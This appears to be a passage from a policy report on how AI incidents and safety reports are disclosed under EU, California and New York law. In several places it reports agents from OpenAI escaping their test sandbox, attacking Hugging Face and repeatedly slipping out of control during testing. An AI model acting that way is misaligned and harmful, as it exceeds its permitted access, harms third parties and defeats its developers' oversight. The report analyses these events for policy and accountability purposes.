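Cybersecurity offers better evidence on what publication does. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that once a software flaw became public, a company that had not yet fixed it was about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Publication adds pressure that a private warning does not, but it also reveals the flaw to attackers. Security researchers therefore usually warn the company first and publish after a set period, often 90 days.

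*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimates that American state laws on notifying people about data breaches reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1 percent on average. States adopted these laws at different times, so the researchers could compare identity theft before and after each law. The benefit is modest, and it comes from telling people about their own data, which they can act on by changing a password or watching a bank account. A general announcement that an AI agent misbehaved gives most readers nothing comparable to do.

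A public notice can still be useful to specialists. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an unidentified agent had attacked its platform, so every AI developer could learn of the attack. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that the agent was its own. The two companies might have made the connection privately even without the announcement, because OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about its findings. But if the responsible company had been less willing to come forward, the public notice would have given outsiders a reason to look for it.

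The argument for confidentiality is strongest for technical details, which could help someone repeat the attack, and for the first few days, when investigators may not yet know the cause. Neither reason justifies keeping a break-in secret for months. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants a law requiring developers to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. These records would let outsiders check a company's account, but they could contain working attacks and victims' private data, so they would need careful editing before they were published.

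A developer can combine the two approaches by giving each recipient the information it can use.

| When | Recipient | What to send |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as the developer suspects its model | The victim | What the model accessed, and what the victim should check |
| Within the Code's deadline | AI Office | The known facts, including uncertain ones, and planned corrective measures |
| Within days, once the victim has secured its systems | Public | What happened, which models took part, when the developer found out and what it doesn't yet know |
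| After the affected companies have fixed the flaws | Public | The causes, any missed warnings and the changes made, without reusable attack methods |
| At regular intervals | Public | Near misses, grouped by type |

The first public notice should include the date on which the developer found out about the problem. One of OpenAI's teams had seen agents reach the internet in May, but the company's early disclosures left out the warnings it had missed, so for five weeks readers could have thought the break-in was a sudden failure.

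## Finding out what the AI Office has been told

A developer can often choose how much to tell the public about an incident, but it has to answer the AI Office's questions. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act let the Office demand documents, test models and require changes. Most of what the Office learns is confidential. Outsiders can ask for documents under the EU's general access law, though a request for a company's safety report would often fail, at least in part.

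### What the AI Office can demand

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer for the documentation it keeps under Articles 53 and 55, and for any other information needed to check compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, set a deadline and mention the fines for a misleading answer. Lawyers may reply for the company, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

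If the documents don't show whether a developer complies, the Office can test the model itself. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, it can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, specifies how much access the Office can demand. This may include the source code, the model's parameters, the servers it runs on and everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so the developer can't see what the testers tried.

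The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests, but it must take into account any contracts the experts have had with developers in the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which evaluate models inside Anthropic or OpenAI, all have such contracts. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude them, but the Commission may have to choose between experts who know these companies well and experts who have no ties to the companies.

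Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can request that a developer meet its documentation duties, reduce a serious risk found in testing, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer of a systemic-risk model can instead offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding before closing the matter. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the evidence appears to show a breach.

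### What a developer can hold back

Developers can't use trade secrecy as a reason to refuse to answer the Office, because the information they provide under Article 53 can include trade secrets, which Article 78 protects. They can object that a request is excessive, since the Office may request additional information under Article 91 only if it is necessary for assessing compliance, and Article 78 limits authorities to requesting what is strictly necessary.

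According to Madden's *The EU AI Act’s disclosure requirements and legal privilege*, there may be another exception for legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers. Articles 91 and 92 don't mention privilege. The law firm Orrick's *The EU AI Act* draws lessons from the Commission's competition investigations, and the courts would probably do the same. In *AM & S Europe v Commission* (1982), the EU's Court of Justice protected a company's correspondence with independent lawyers about its defence, provided the lawyers were entitled to practise in a member state. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010), it refused to protect advice from a company's in-house lawyers.

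If those rulings apply to the AI Act, OpenAI could not withhold a memo by its in-house lawyers on whether it had to report an incident. It also could not withhold advice given by American lawyers who aren't admitted to practise in Europe. Sending an existing test report to a lawyer would not make the report privileged.

Competition law also limits what the Commission can ask. Under *Orkem v Commission* (1989), it can demand facts and documents but cannot force a company to admit that it broke the law. It could therefore ask OpenAI when its staff first saw a security alert and what they wrote to one another, but not whether ignoring the alert was a breach.

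### The requests of August 2026

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Each was titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, infers that the Office expected recipients to have checked whether the rules cover their models, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply.

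More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Euractiv, Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a summary of training content or had ignored informal questions about copyright.

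Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Virkkunen mentioned questions about protection against theft, outside evaluation, monitoring and how developers respond to safety recommendations from outsiders. She said the Commission had not written to every developer because it was already in close contact with some of them. A company that received no request may have been cooperating, or the Commission may not have reached it yet.

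In August, the Commission did not name the companies that had received requests. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether they had received one. On 1 September, the Commission confirmed the number of companies and the main subjects but gave no details of its talks with them, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a particular company without a public summary has had to explain itself.

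The first confirmed recipients were OpenAI and Anthropic, which received requests about their models' break-ins. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on these requests on 9 October. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises the Commission's later description of its questions:

- how many incidents occurred
- where they affected the EU
- how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices
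- whether new models are becoming harder to monitor

By early December, both companies had replied. The Commission has not disclosed what they wrote.

The August requests have had no obvious effect on missing summaries. In the AI Accountability Lab's counts, the share of models with a summary barely changed between August and December. New releases also affect that share, so some developers may still have published summaries because the Office asked them to, but outsiders cannot link any given summary to a request.

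### From a request to a fine

If a developer ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for not answering, according to Euractiv. Before fining a developer for breaking the Act's other rules, the Commission sends it preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to respond in writing. The implementing regulation gives some people much more access to the evidence than others.

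| Person | Access under the implementing regulation |
|---|---|
| Developer under investigation | Documents cited in the findings, with confidential material removed |
| Its outside lawyers and technical experts | Normally the unredacted file, except for authorities' internal documents, on condition that they keep it secret |
| Downstream company whose complaint led to the case | A chance to comment before the Commission closes the case, but no right to see the file |
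| Anyone else | None |

A case can remain confidential for a long time. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) gives the Commission five years after the conduct ends to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. The Commission could therefore fine a developer in late 2036 for something it did in late 2026, and court proceedings could extend the limit.

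### What Article 78 keeps confidential

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, the Commission and anyone else who helps apply the Act must protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and public security. They must also delete data once it is no longer needed for the purpose for which they obtained it. Deletion reduces the risk of a leak, but it may leave nothing for a historian or journalist to request later.

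The duty of confidentiality has limits. Article 78 preserves the authorities' rights and duties to issue warnings, so the Commission could alert the public to a dangerous model. The article also refers to exceptions in the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, such as the one for people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest.

Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, argue that a company should have to prove that information is secret, and that an authority should decide. They rely on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet* (2025), which began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the credit-scoring company could not withhold an explanation merely by claiming a trade secret. It had to show the information to the authority or court, which would weigh the two sides'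 interests.

The case supports their general principle, but it concerned a person's right to learn how a company had used her own data. A newspaper that wants to read a Model Report has no such right. Margoni and King acknowledge that the case arose under data protection law but argue that its reasoning extends to other situations involving fundamental rights. Their argument is more persuasive for the public summary of training content than for Model Reports, because the Act requires the summary so that people can exercise their rights.

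The Commission already has a similar procedure for cases that may end in a fine. It can require a company to justify each claim of secrecy, supply a version with the secrets removed and describe every redaction. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as non-confidential. It can also disclose confidential information if it finds an overriding interest in doing so, after giving the company a chance to object. Applying the same procedure to Model Reports would make developers separate real secrets from material they would prefer not to publish, but it would add to the AI Office's work.

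### Requesting a Model Report

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right to documents held by the EU institutions, including those received from companies. Applicants don't have to explain why they want a document. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer and can take another 15 for a very large request. Someone whose request fails can ask the Commission to reconsider, then go to the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman, whose recommendations are not binding.

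The right covers only existing documents that the institution holds. A request for Alder's technical documentation would fail if the AI Office had never asked the developer for it. A Model Report is a better document to request because developers that follow the Code's safety chapter send it to the Office without being asked.

The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. A general appeal to openness is usually not enough, and evidence that a hidden flaw was endangering patients in many hospitals would be a much stronger argument. If disclosure would harm public security, the Commission must refuse access regardless of the public interest. If only part of a document falls under an exception, the Commission should release the rest.

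#### The medicine trial

*PTC Therapeutics v EMA* concerned a report on a clinical study of PTC's drug for a muscle-wasting disease. A rival company requested the report from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which decided to release it after removing details such as batch numbers and dates that could identify patients. PTC argued that the entire report was confidential.

PTC lost, first in the General Court and then in the Court of Justice in 2020. The judges held that a company must identify the sensitive passages and explain specifically how their release would harm it. The harm must be reasonably foreseeable, not just hypothetical. Because PTC had not shown that the remaining text was confidential, the EMA did not have to look for an overriding public interest in releasing it.

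A Model Report, like a clinical study report, is evidence about a product's safety that a company submits to a public authority. If the Commission examined Alder 2's report passage by passage, a request might have these results.

| Part of the report | Likely answer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model's name, report's date and section headings | Release | Disclosure would rarely harm the developer |
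| Text the developer has already published | Release | It is no longer secret |
| Overall test results and reasons for releasing the model | Uncertain | The developer would have to show specific harm, but the Commission might need to protect an investigation |
| Development plans for the next six months | Refusal | Rivals could use them |
| Sample answers from weapons tests and exact safeguard settings | Refusal | Disclosure could endanger public security |

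But the EMA wanted to release its document and the company sued to stop it, whereas an applicant for a Model Report might have to sue a Commission that doesn't want to release it. The court held in *PTC* that an authority may presume whole categories of documents to be confidential but doesn't have to. That discretion helped the EMA defend publication, but the Commission could use it to refuse access.

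The Commission would have the strongest grounds for refusing access once it had opened proceedings. In *Commission v EnBW* (2014), the Court of Justice allowed it to presume that releasing documents from a cartel case would harm commercial interests and the investigation. Competition law has its own rules on who may see the file, and the implementing regulation now contains similar rules for AI cases. *PTC* did not involve an investigation file of this kind. A Model Report that the Office receives routinely is closer to the medicine report in that case, so an applicant has a better chance of obtaining it before proceedings begin.

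#### The glyphosate studies

In *Hautala v EFSA* (2019), members of the European Parliament sought unpublished studies on whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer. The European Food Safety Authority had released some findings but withheld the parts describing the methods and discussing the results. The General Court annulled the authority's refusal to release those parts.

The MEPs won because EU law presumes an overriding public interest in disclosing information about emissions into the environment. Farmers spray glyphosate on fields, so the court counted studies of its effects as information about emissions. The regulator therefore could not withhold them to protect the manufacturers' commercial interests.

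The ruling gives little help to someone who wants a model's hacking test results, because a cyberattack is not an emission. It might help with the energy figures in a developer's technical documentation, since producing electricity can release carbon dioxide. But the link to emissions is much less direct than it is for a chemical sprayed on crops, and the presumption doesn't apply to investigations into possible breaches of EU law.

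Even a successful request may take too long. The final ruling in *PTC* came more than four years after the EMA's decision, and the glyphosate applicants waited two years for theirs. Developers of the most capable models normally update their Model Reports every six months, so the report an applicant receives may describe a model the company no longer sells.

Applicants could instead ask for the August questionnaire without any company's answers. It would show outsiders what the Office checks, and it should contain few trade secrets. The Commission might argue that publishing it would help other developers prepare evasive answers, but more than 30 companies already have the questions.

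### Complaints and whistleblowers

Outsiders can give the Office evidence of a breach without knowing what the developer has told the Office. Mätzler reports that the Office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream companies.

Article 89 of the Act gives downstream companies a formal right to complain. The hiring company that uses Alder could complain if the developer refused to supply the information the company needs to comply with the Act. It would have to describe the facts, identify the provisions it thinks the developer broke and explain why. It could then comment before the Commission closed any case resulting from its complaint. A novelist can report a false training summary, but the implementing regulation gives her no equivalent right to comment.

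Whistleblowers may have better evidence than either of them. An engineer who ran a test can tell whether the company reported it accurately, which nobody outside the company can do without its records. The AI Office's reporting tool lets people report anonymously and exchange further messages with the Office. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation by their employers. It protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, such as when an authority has not taken appropriate action within the time allowed, generally three months.

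Member states' laws put whistleblower protection into effect, so an engineer employed in California may not be able to rely on it. This is a serious weakness because American companies develop many of the models the Office supervises. An anonymous report is safer, but in a small team the company may guess who sent it.

### What the AI Office publishes

The Office publishes guidelines, FAQs and the list of companies that have signed the Code. Much of what the public knows about its enforcement comes from interviews and spokespeople's answers to journalists. The Office also reports to official bodies. Uuk notes that on 16 November it updated the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which includes civil society and business representatives, on its enforcement.

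Cornelißen (2026), citing the news site heise, reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that in September the Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU. The refusal is hard to justify by trade secrecy, since a company that offers a model to customers has already revealed that it exists. The list of systemic-risk models that the Act requires the Commission to publish should answer at least part of the question.

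The Office could publish more about its supervision without releasing any company's answers. It could report every six months how many requests it had sent on each subject, how many companies had replied on time and how many models it had tested. Naming the recipients is harder because readers might treat a routine question as an accusation. The Commission could name the company and summarise its findings after closing an inquiry.

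### How many people read the answers

Before its enforcement powers began, 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter recommended 100. With 40, the Office had roughly three to eight people for each developer the drafters expected the chapter to cover. By comparison, METR has six people working inside Anthropic alone.

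The comparison is rough, because some of the 40 may do other safety work, and the Office can also call on outside experts and the EU's cybersecurity agency. That is probably enough people to read the main reports, but independently testing every important model would take many more, particularly if developers release new versions every few months.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups, two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell complain that the strictest duties depend on developers' own statements. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Office can repeat a test if it has access to the model, but computing power is harder to check. Article 91 lets the Commission request information from the developer, not from the cloud company that rented out the chips, so the Commission may have to rely on invoices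 that the developer supplies.

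## Working under laws that require publication

Outsiders have to request most of what the AI Office holds, and the Commission can often refuse. Some other laws require developers to publish information about safety or training data. One is the EU's Digital Services Act, which now applies to ChatGPT. The others are two California laws, one on safety and one on training data, and a New York safety law that takes effect in January 2027.

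### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, according to Slaughter and May. It was the first chatbot designated under the DSA. OpenAI had reported 159 million monthly users in the EU, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.

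The AI Act regulates OpenAI's models, while the DSA regulates ChatGPT as a service. Article 34 of the DSA requires OpenAI to assess how the service could spread illegal content or harm fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, children or users' well-being. If ChatGPT gave thousands of German voters the wrong polling date, the problem would belong in a DSA report, even if the underlying model was no more dangerous than competing models.

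PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation* suggests that OpenAI may need to coordinate its model tests, safeguards and compliance documents across the two laws. Businesses do not take on the DSA duties merely by using OpenAI's models in their own products.

The overlap could also reduce what OpenAI has to do under the AI Act. Recital 118 presumes that a model built into a very large search engine meets the Act's corresponding duties if the company manages its risks under the DSA, unless the model has significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover. An agent escaping during training would be one such risk, because no ChatGPT user is involved. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect answers to many of the open questions only as the Commission begins to supervise the service.

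### The full report and the edited one

Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, lists OpenAI's new duties, which include risk assessments, annual independent audits and access to internal data for vetted researchers. Article 42 of the DSA determines who can read the results:

1. OpenAI assesses the risks by the date its duties begin, and then at least once a year.
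2. An independent auditor, paid by OpenAI, checks each year whether the company complied.
3. OpenAI sends the full risk assessment, an account of its safeguards and the audit report to the Commission and a national regulator.
4. Within three months of receiving the audit report, OpenAI publishes these documents.

OpenAI may remove confidential information from the public version, along with anything that would weaken the service's security, undermine public security or harm users. It must explain the removals to the regulators but not to the public.

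OpenAI has to comply by January 2027, so its first risk assessment is due by then. If the first audit takes a full year, OpenAI will receive the audit report around January 2028 and could wait until April to publish the assessment. The first large platforms followed a similar timetable. Their duties began in August 2023, and they published their first assessments in November 2024. OpenAI must publish a separate report by about March 2027, but it will mainly cover content moderation and user numbers.

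In 2025, a coalition of European civil society groups reviewed the platforms' first risk assessments. The coalition complained that the assessments focused on harmful posts rather than on the design features that spread them, and that they gave too little data to show whether the safeguards worked. The groups campaign for stricter regulation, but readers can check the complaint about missing data against the published reports.

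Researchers may learn more from a service's unpublished data than from its reports. Under Article 40 of the DSA, a national regulator can approve researchers to study that data. The AI Act gives them no such right. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, so a novelist could not use Article 40 to find out whether OpenAI trained on her book.

### Safety reports in California and New York

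California's safety law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the EU's safety duties would apply to a model trained using 5 × 10^25 operations, but not California's main ones.

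These companies must publish a safety framework that covers their risk thresholds, their safeguards, their use of outside evaluators and how they manage risks from internal models. By the day they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, the results and how much outside evaluators took part. A system card can contain all of this. The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

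Under Measure 10.2 of the EU's Code of Practice, developers publish a safety summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. California's SB 53 requires publication without that condition and sets a deadline for it. But the state receives less information under SB 53 than the AI Office does under the Code. The AI Office receives the full Framework and Model Report, while California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and, normally every three months, summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. SB 53 does not require companies to send anyone the complete test results behind a published summary.

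Under California's SB 53, companies may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the original for five years. Neither the DSA nor Measure 10.2 guarantees readers such an explanation. However, a company can leave an awkward result out of a summary without redacting anything. SB 53 limits this by banning materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

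New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies most of these rules. The state's official code, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives 1 January 2027 as its effective date, so the law was not yet in force in December 2026. The amended text, from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is stricter than California's in several places:

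- Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in the safety framework.
- They have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.
- Fines reach $3 million for repeat violations, whereas California's maximum is always $1 million.
- A new office in the state's financial regulator can consider further publication requirements.

The office's power may matter most in the long run, because the office could require more informative reports without waiting for the legislature. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats the level of detail in safety frameworks as one of the main choices still to be made in California.

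Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring companies to publish safety frameworks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. The argument is reasonable, but the approach leaves each company to decide what it will promise.

### Incidents remain confidential

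Neither California nor New York requires developers to publish incident reports, and both exempt the reports from their public records laws. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised totals, and New York's office must do the same from 2028. The EU has no equivalent requirement.

The Californian totals may omit the best-known incident of 2026. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face, because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but this reason is weaker. The exclusion applies only to tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability.

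Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED after the break-in that he still considered the law strong. By September, he was calling its failure to cover the hack a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The EU's Code, by contrast, covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt.

### Alleged breaches of SB 53

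Companies have to publish their safety frameworks and follow them, so outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it did. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking its promises more than once.

The first accusation, which Fortune (2026) reported in February, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project said this rating required extra safeguards against deception and sabotage, which OpenAI did not appear to have put in place. OpenAI rejected this reading of its framework but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", and ambiguity can benefit a company that writes its own rules.

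In May, OpenAI published a new framework for complying with SB 53, in which it promised to place each model in one of three risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The company said it was "confident" that it complied.

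If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its own framework. If it assigned them but kept them private, it may have omitted results that SB 53 requires it to summarise. Its best defence is that it published assessments under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra's hacking ability "critical" in them. But according to the Midas Project, that policy does not include an assessment of loss of control, so the defence would leave one of the four risks unaddressed.

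Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and none appears to have been announced by early December 2026. His office served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026). The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

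According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By mid-October, it had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving. The two counts may use different definitions, but the public learned the larger number from a lawsuit rather than from a report required by SB 53. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages.

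### Training data under AB 2013

California's training-data law, AB 2013, has no threshold for computing power or revenue. It applies to generative AI systems released since 1 January 2022 and available to Californians. Developers had to post their first statements about training data by 1 January 2026, and they must post a new one before each release or substantial modification. The EU gave developers of older models until August 2027 to comply with its rules.

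AB 2013 lists twelve kinds of information. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer first used them. Developers must also explain how they cleaned the data and why, which the EU template largely leaves out. But AB 2013 requires only a "high-level summary" and provides no official form.

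The first statements published under California's training data law were general. Google's, for example, said that its data "may include" copyrighted material. xAI had already sued over the law in December 2025, arguing that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). But by August 2026, xAI had published a summary for Grok under the EU's rules. The EU template may have been easier to accept because it gives companies explicit ways to protect trade secrets. The EU can also impose much larger fines.

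### The laws side by side

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What the public gets | What only authorities get | What readers learn about removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, for ChatGPT | Strictest duties apply from January 2027 | Edited risk assessments and audit reports | Full versions, with reasons for removals | Nothing required |
| SB 53 | In force | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | The kind of information removed, and why |
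| RAISE Act | Applies from 1 January 2027 | The same, with a more detailed framework | The same, plus ownership details | The same |
| AB 2013 | In force | A description of training data | Nothing | Nothing required |
| AI Act and Code of Practice | In force | A summary of training content, and safety summaries where necessary | Technical documentation, full safety reports and incident reports | Nothing required for safety summaries |

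### Writing one report for several laws

Suppose the developer of Alder 2 trained it with 2 × 10^26 operations, has revenue of $600 million and runs a chatbot with 50 million monthly users in the EU. Once the Commission designates the chatbot, every law in the table applies.

| Part of the report | AI Act and Code | SB 53 and RAISE Act | AB 2013 | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, model and intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes, as background | Yes, as background |
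| Sources of training data | Yes | Not required | Yes, with cleaning and purpose added | Only if they contribute to a risk |
| Weapons and hacking tests | Yes | Yes | No | Only if they bear on the chatbot's risks |
| Effects on elections and children | Only if they amount to a systemic risk | Rarely | No | Yes |

Only the basic description of the model can go into every document unchanged. The developer can use one system card for both American safety laws and for the public summary under the Code. The card should follow the American rule on redactions throughout, since this also gives European readers more information. The full Model Report for the AI Office must stay separate, because the developer can't remove commercial secrets from it.

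Using one safety framework for both the EU and California carries a legal risk. Under SB 53, California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, even where the company promised more than the law required. OpenAI may have written its May 2026 framework for both jurisdictions, since the four risks it covers match those in the EU Code. The company could argue that its promises on manipulation aren't enforceable because manipulation alone is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but that argument would not cover loss of control. Alder 2's developer should state which law each promise is meant to satisfy.

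Incident reports also have to be handled separately under each law. If an Alder 2 agent steals a company's private data without hurting anyone, the developer may have five days to notify the AI Office and no duty to notify California or New York. If the model escapes control and causes a death, the developer has ten days under the Code, 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer could send all three authorities the same account of the facts within New York's deadline, but it would first have to check how each law defines a reportable incident.

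### Whether compulsory publication has produced more detail

The EU's rules have produced more detail about training data than California's, although both require publication. OpenAI's European summary for GPT-5.5 is vague in places but gives some specific names and dates, while Google's Californian statement does not even make clear whether the data include copyrighted works. The most likely reasons are the EU's template and its larger fines.

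There is little sign that SB 53 has made public reports on safety more detailed. The California Legislature acknowledged in the law that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so not everything they publish now is a result of the law. But California has gained public promises that the state can enforce. The Midas Project could point to the missing risk tiers only because OpenAI had published its framework, and an equivalent promise in a confidential European Framework might have gone unnoticed outside the AI Office.

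## Explaining models to people without technical training

The Midas Project could notice OpenAI's missing risk tiers because monitoring AI companies is its job. A parent or a job applicant could read the same framework and learn very little. To reach these readers, a developer has to not only publish the facts but also make them understandable and give people a way to act on them.

### Publishing, understanding and acting

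The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that publication alone does little to help people decide whom to trust. In *What ought we do?*, a Holberg Prize interview, she says that trustworthiness matters more than trust. The aim is for people to base both trust and mistrust on whether someone is trustworthy.

O'Neill uses the term "intelligent openness" for publication that would help readers. The Royal Society, Britain's science academy, adopted the idea in *Science as an Open Enterprise* (2012), after an inquiry in which O'Neill took part. Information should be accessible, intelligible, usable and assessable, so that people can find it, understand it, use it for their own purposes and judge its reliability. De Wit, in *Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, an essay on O'Neill's work, adds that publishing a great deal of information can look like openness without helping anyone to judge.

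Suppose Alder, an invented language model, reads 81 percent of the dates in scanned CVs correctly. Its developer could publish this as "date extraction (scanned): 0.81" in a long table. More people would understand "Alder gets about one date in five wrong when it reads a scanned CV". A job applicant could act on advice such as "If you send a scanned CV, type your employment dates into the form as well". But the applicant probably doesn't know that the employer uses Alder, so the hiring company would have to pass the advice on. Nobody outside the developer could assess the figure unless the developer published the test documents or let an evaluator repeat the test.

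O'Neill also thinks that rules forcing institutions to be open can undermine trust, according to REF's *O'Neill 1*, a summary of this research for the UK's assessment of its universities. But a disclosure about an AI model should lower trust in the model if the developer tested it badly.

### Why people ignore disclosures

The best-known critics of compulsory disclosure are two American law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. In a summary of their book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, published under the same title, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

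Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011) explained in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review* why mandated disclosure often fails. Legislators like disclosure because it costs the state little and looks like action. Companies have an incentive to comply with the letter of the rule. Readers often lack the time, knowledge or interest to use what they are given. One document may be too long to read, and even short ones become too much when every product comes with its own.

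*The Biggest Lie on the Internet* describes an American experiment in which Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. Its terms of service required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98 percent of the students missed the clause.

Simpler wording may not be enough to help people understand disclosures. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) showed people different versions of a privacy notice and then asked them intimate questions online. Neither a better-designed notice nor a warning label made much difference to what people understood or how much they revealed.

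The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach by ignoring many situations in which disclosure does seem to work. Most of their examples also involve consumers about to sign or buy something. The summary of training content required by the AI Act serves readers such as authors and publishers, who have more reason to read it than someone joining a social network has to read the terms.

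The critique applies much better to the idea that ordinary users will read a system card and choose a safer chatbot. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2015) advises policymakers to ask which problems need regulation and then what would help. The AI Act partly follows that advice, since developers of the most capable models must reduce systemic risks whether or not anyone reads about them.

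### When disclosure works

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) compares 18 disclosure policies and reaches a less gloomy conclusion. Many of the policies failed, and Shen and colleagues cite the book as evidence that public disclosures are often ineffective or even counterproductive. The policies that worked gave people information when they had a decision to make, in a form that fitted how they already made such decisions. Companies then noticed that customers or campaigners were responding, and changed what they did.

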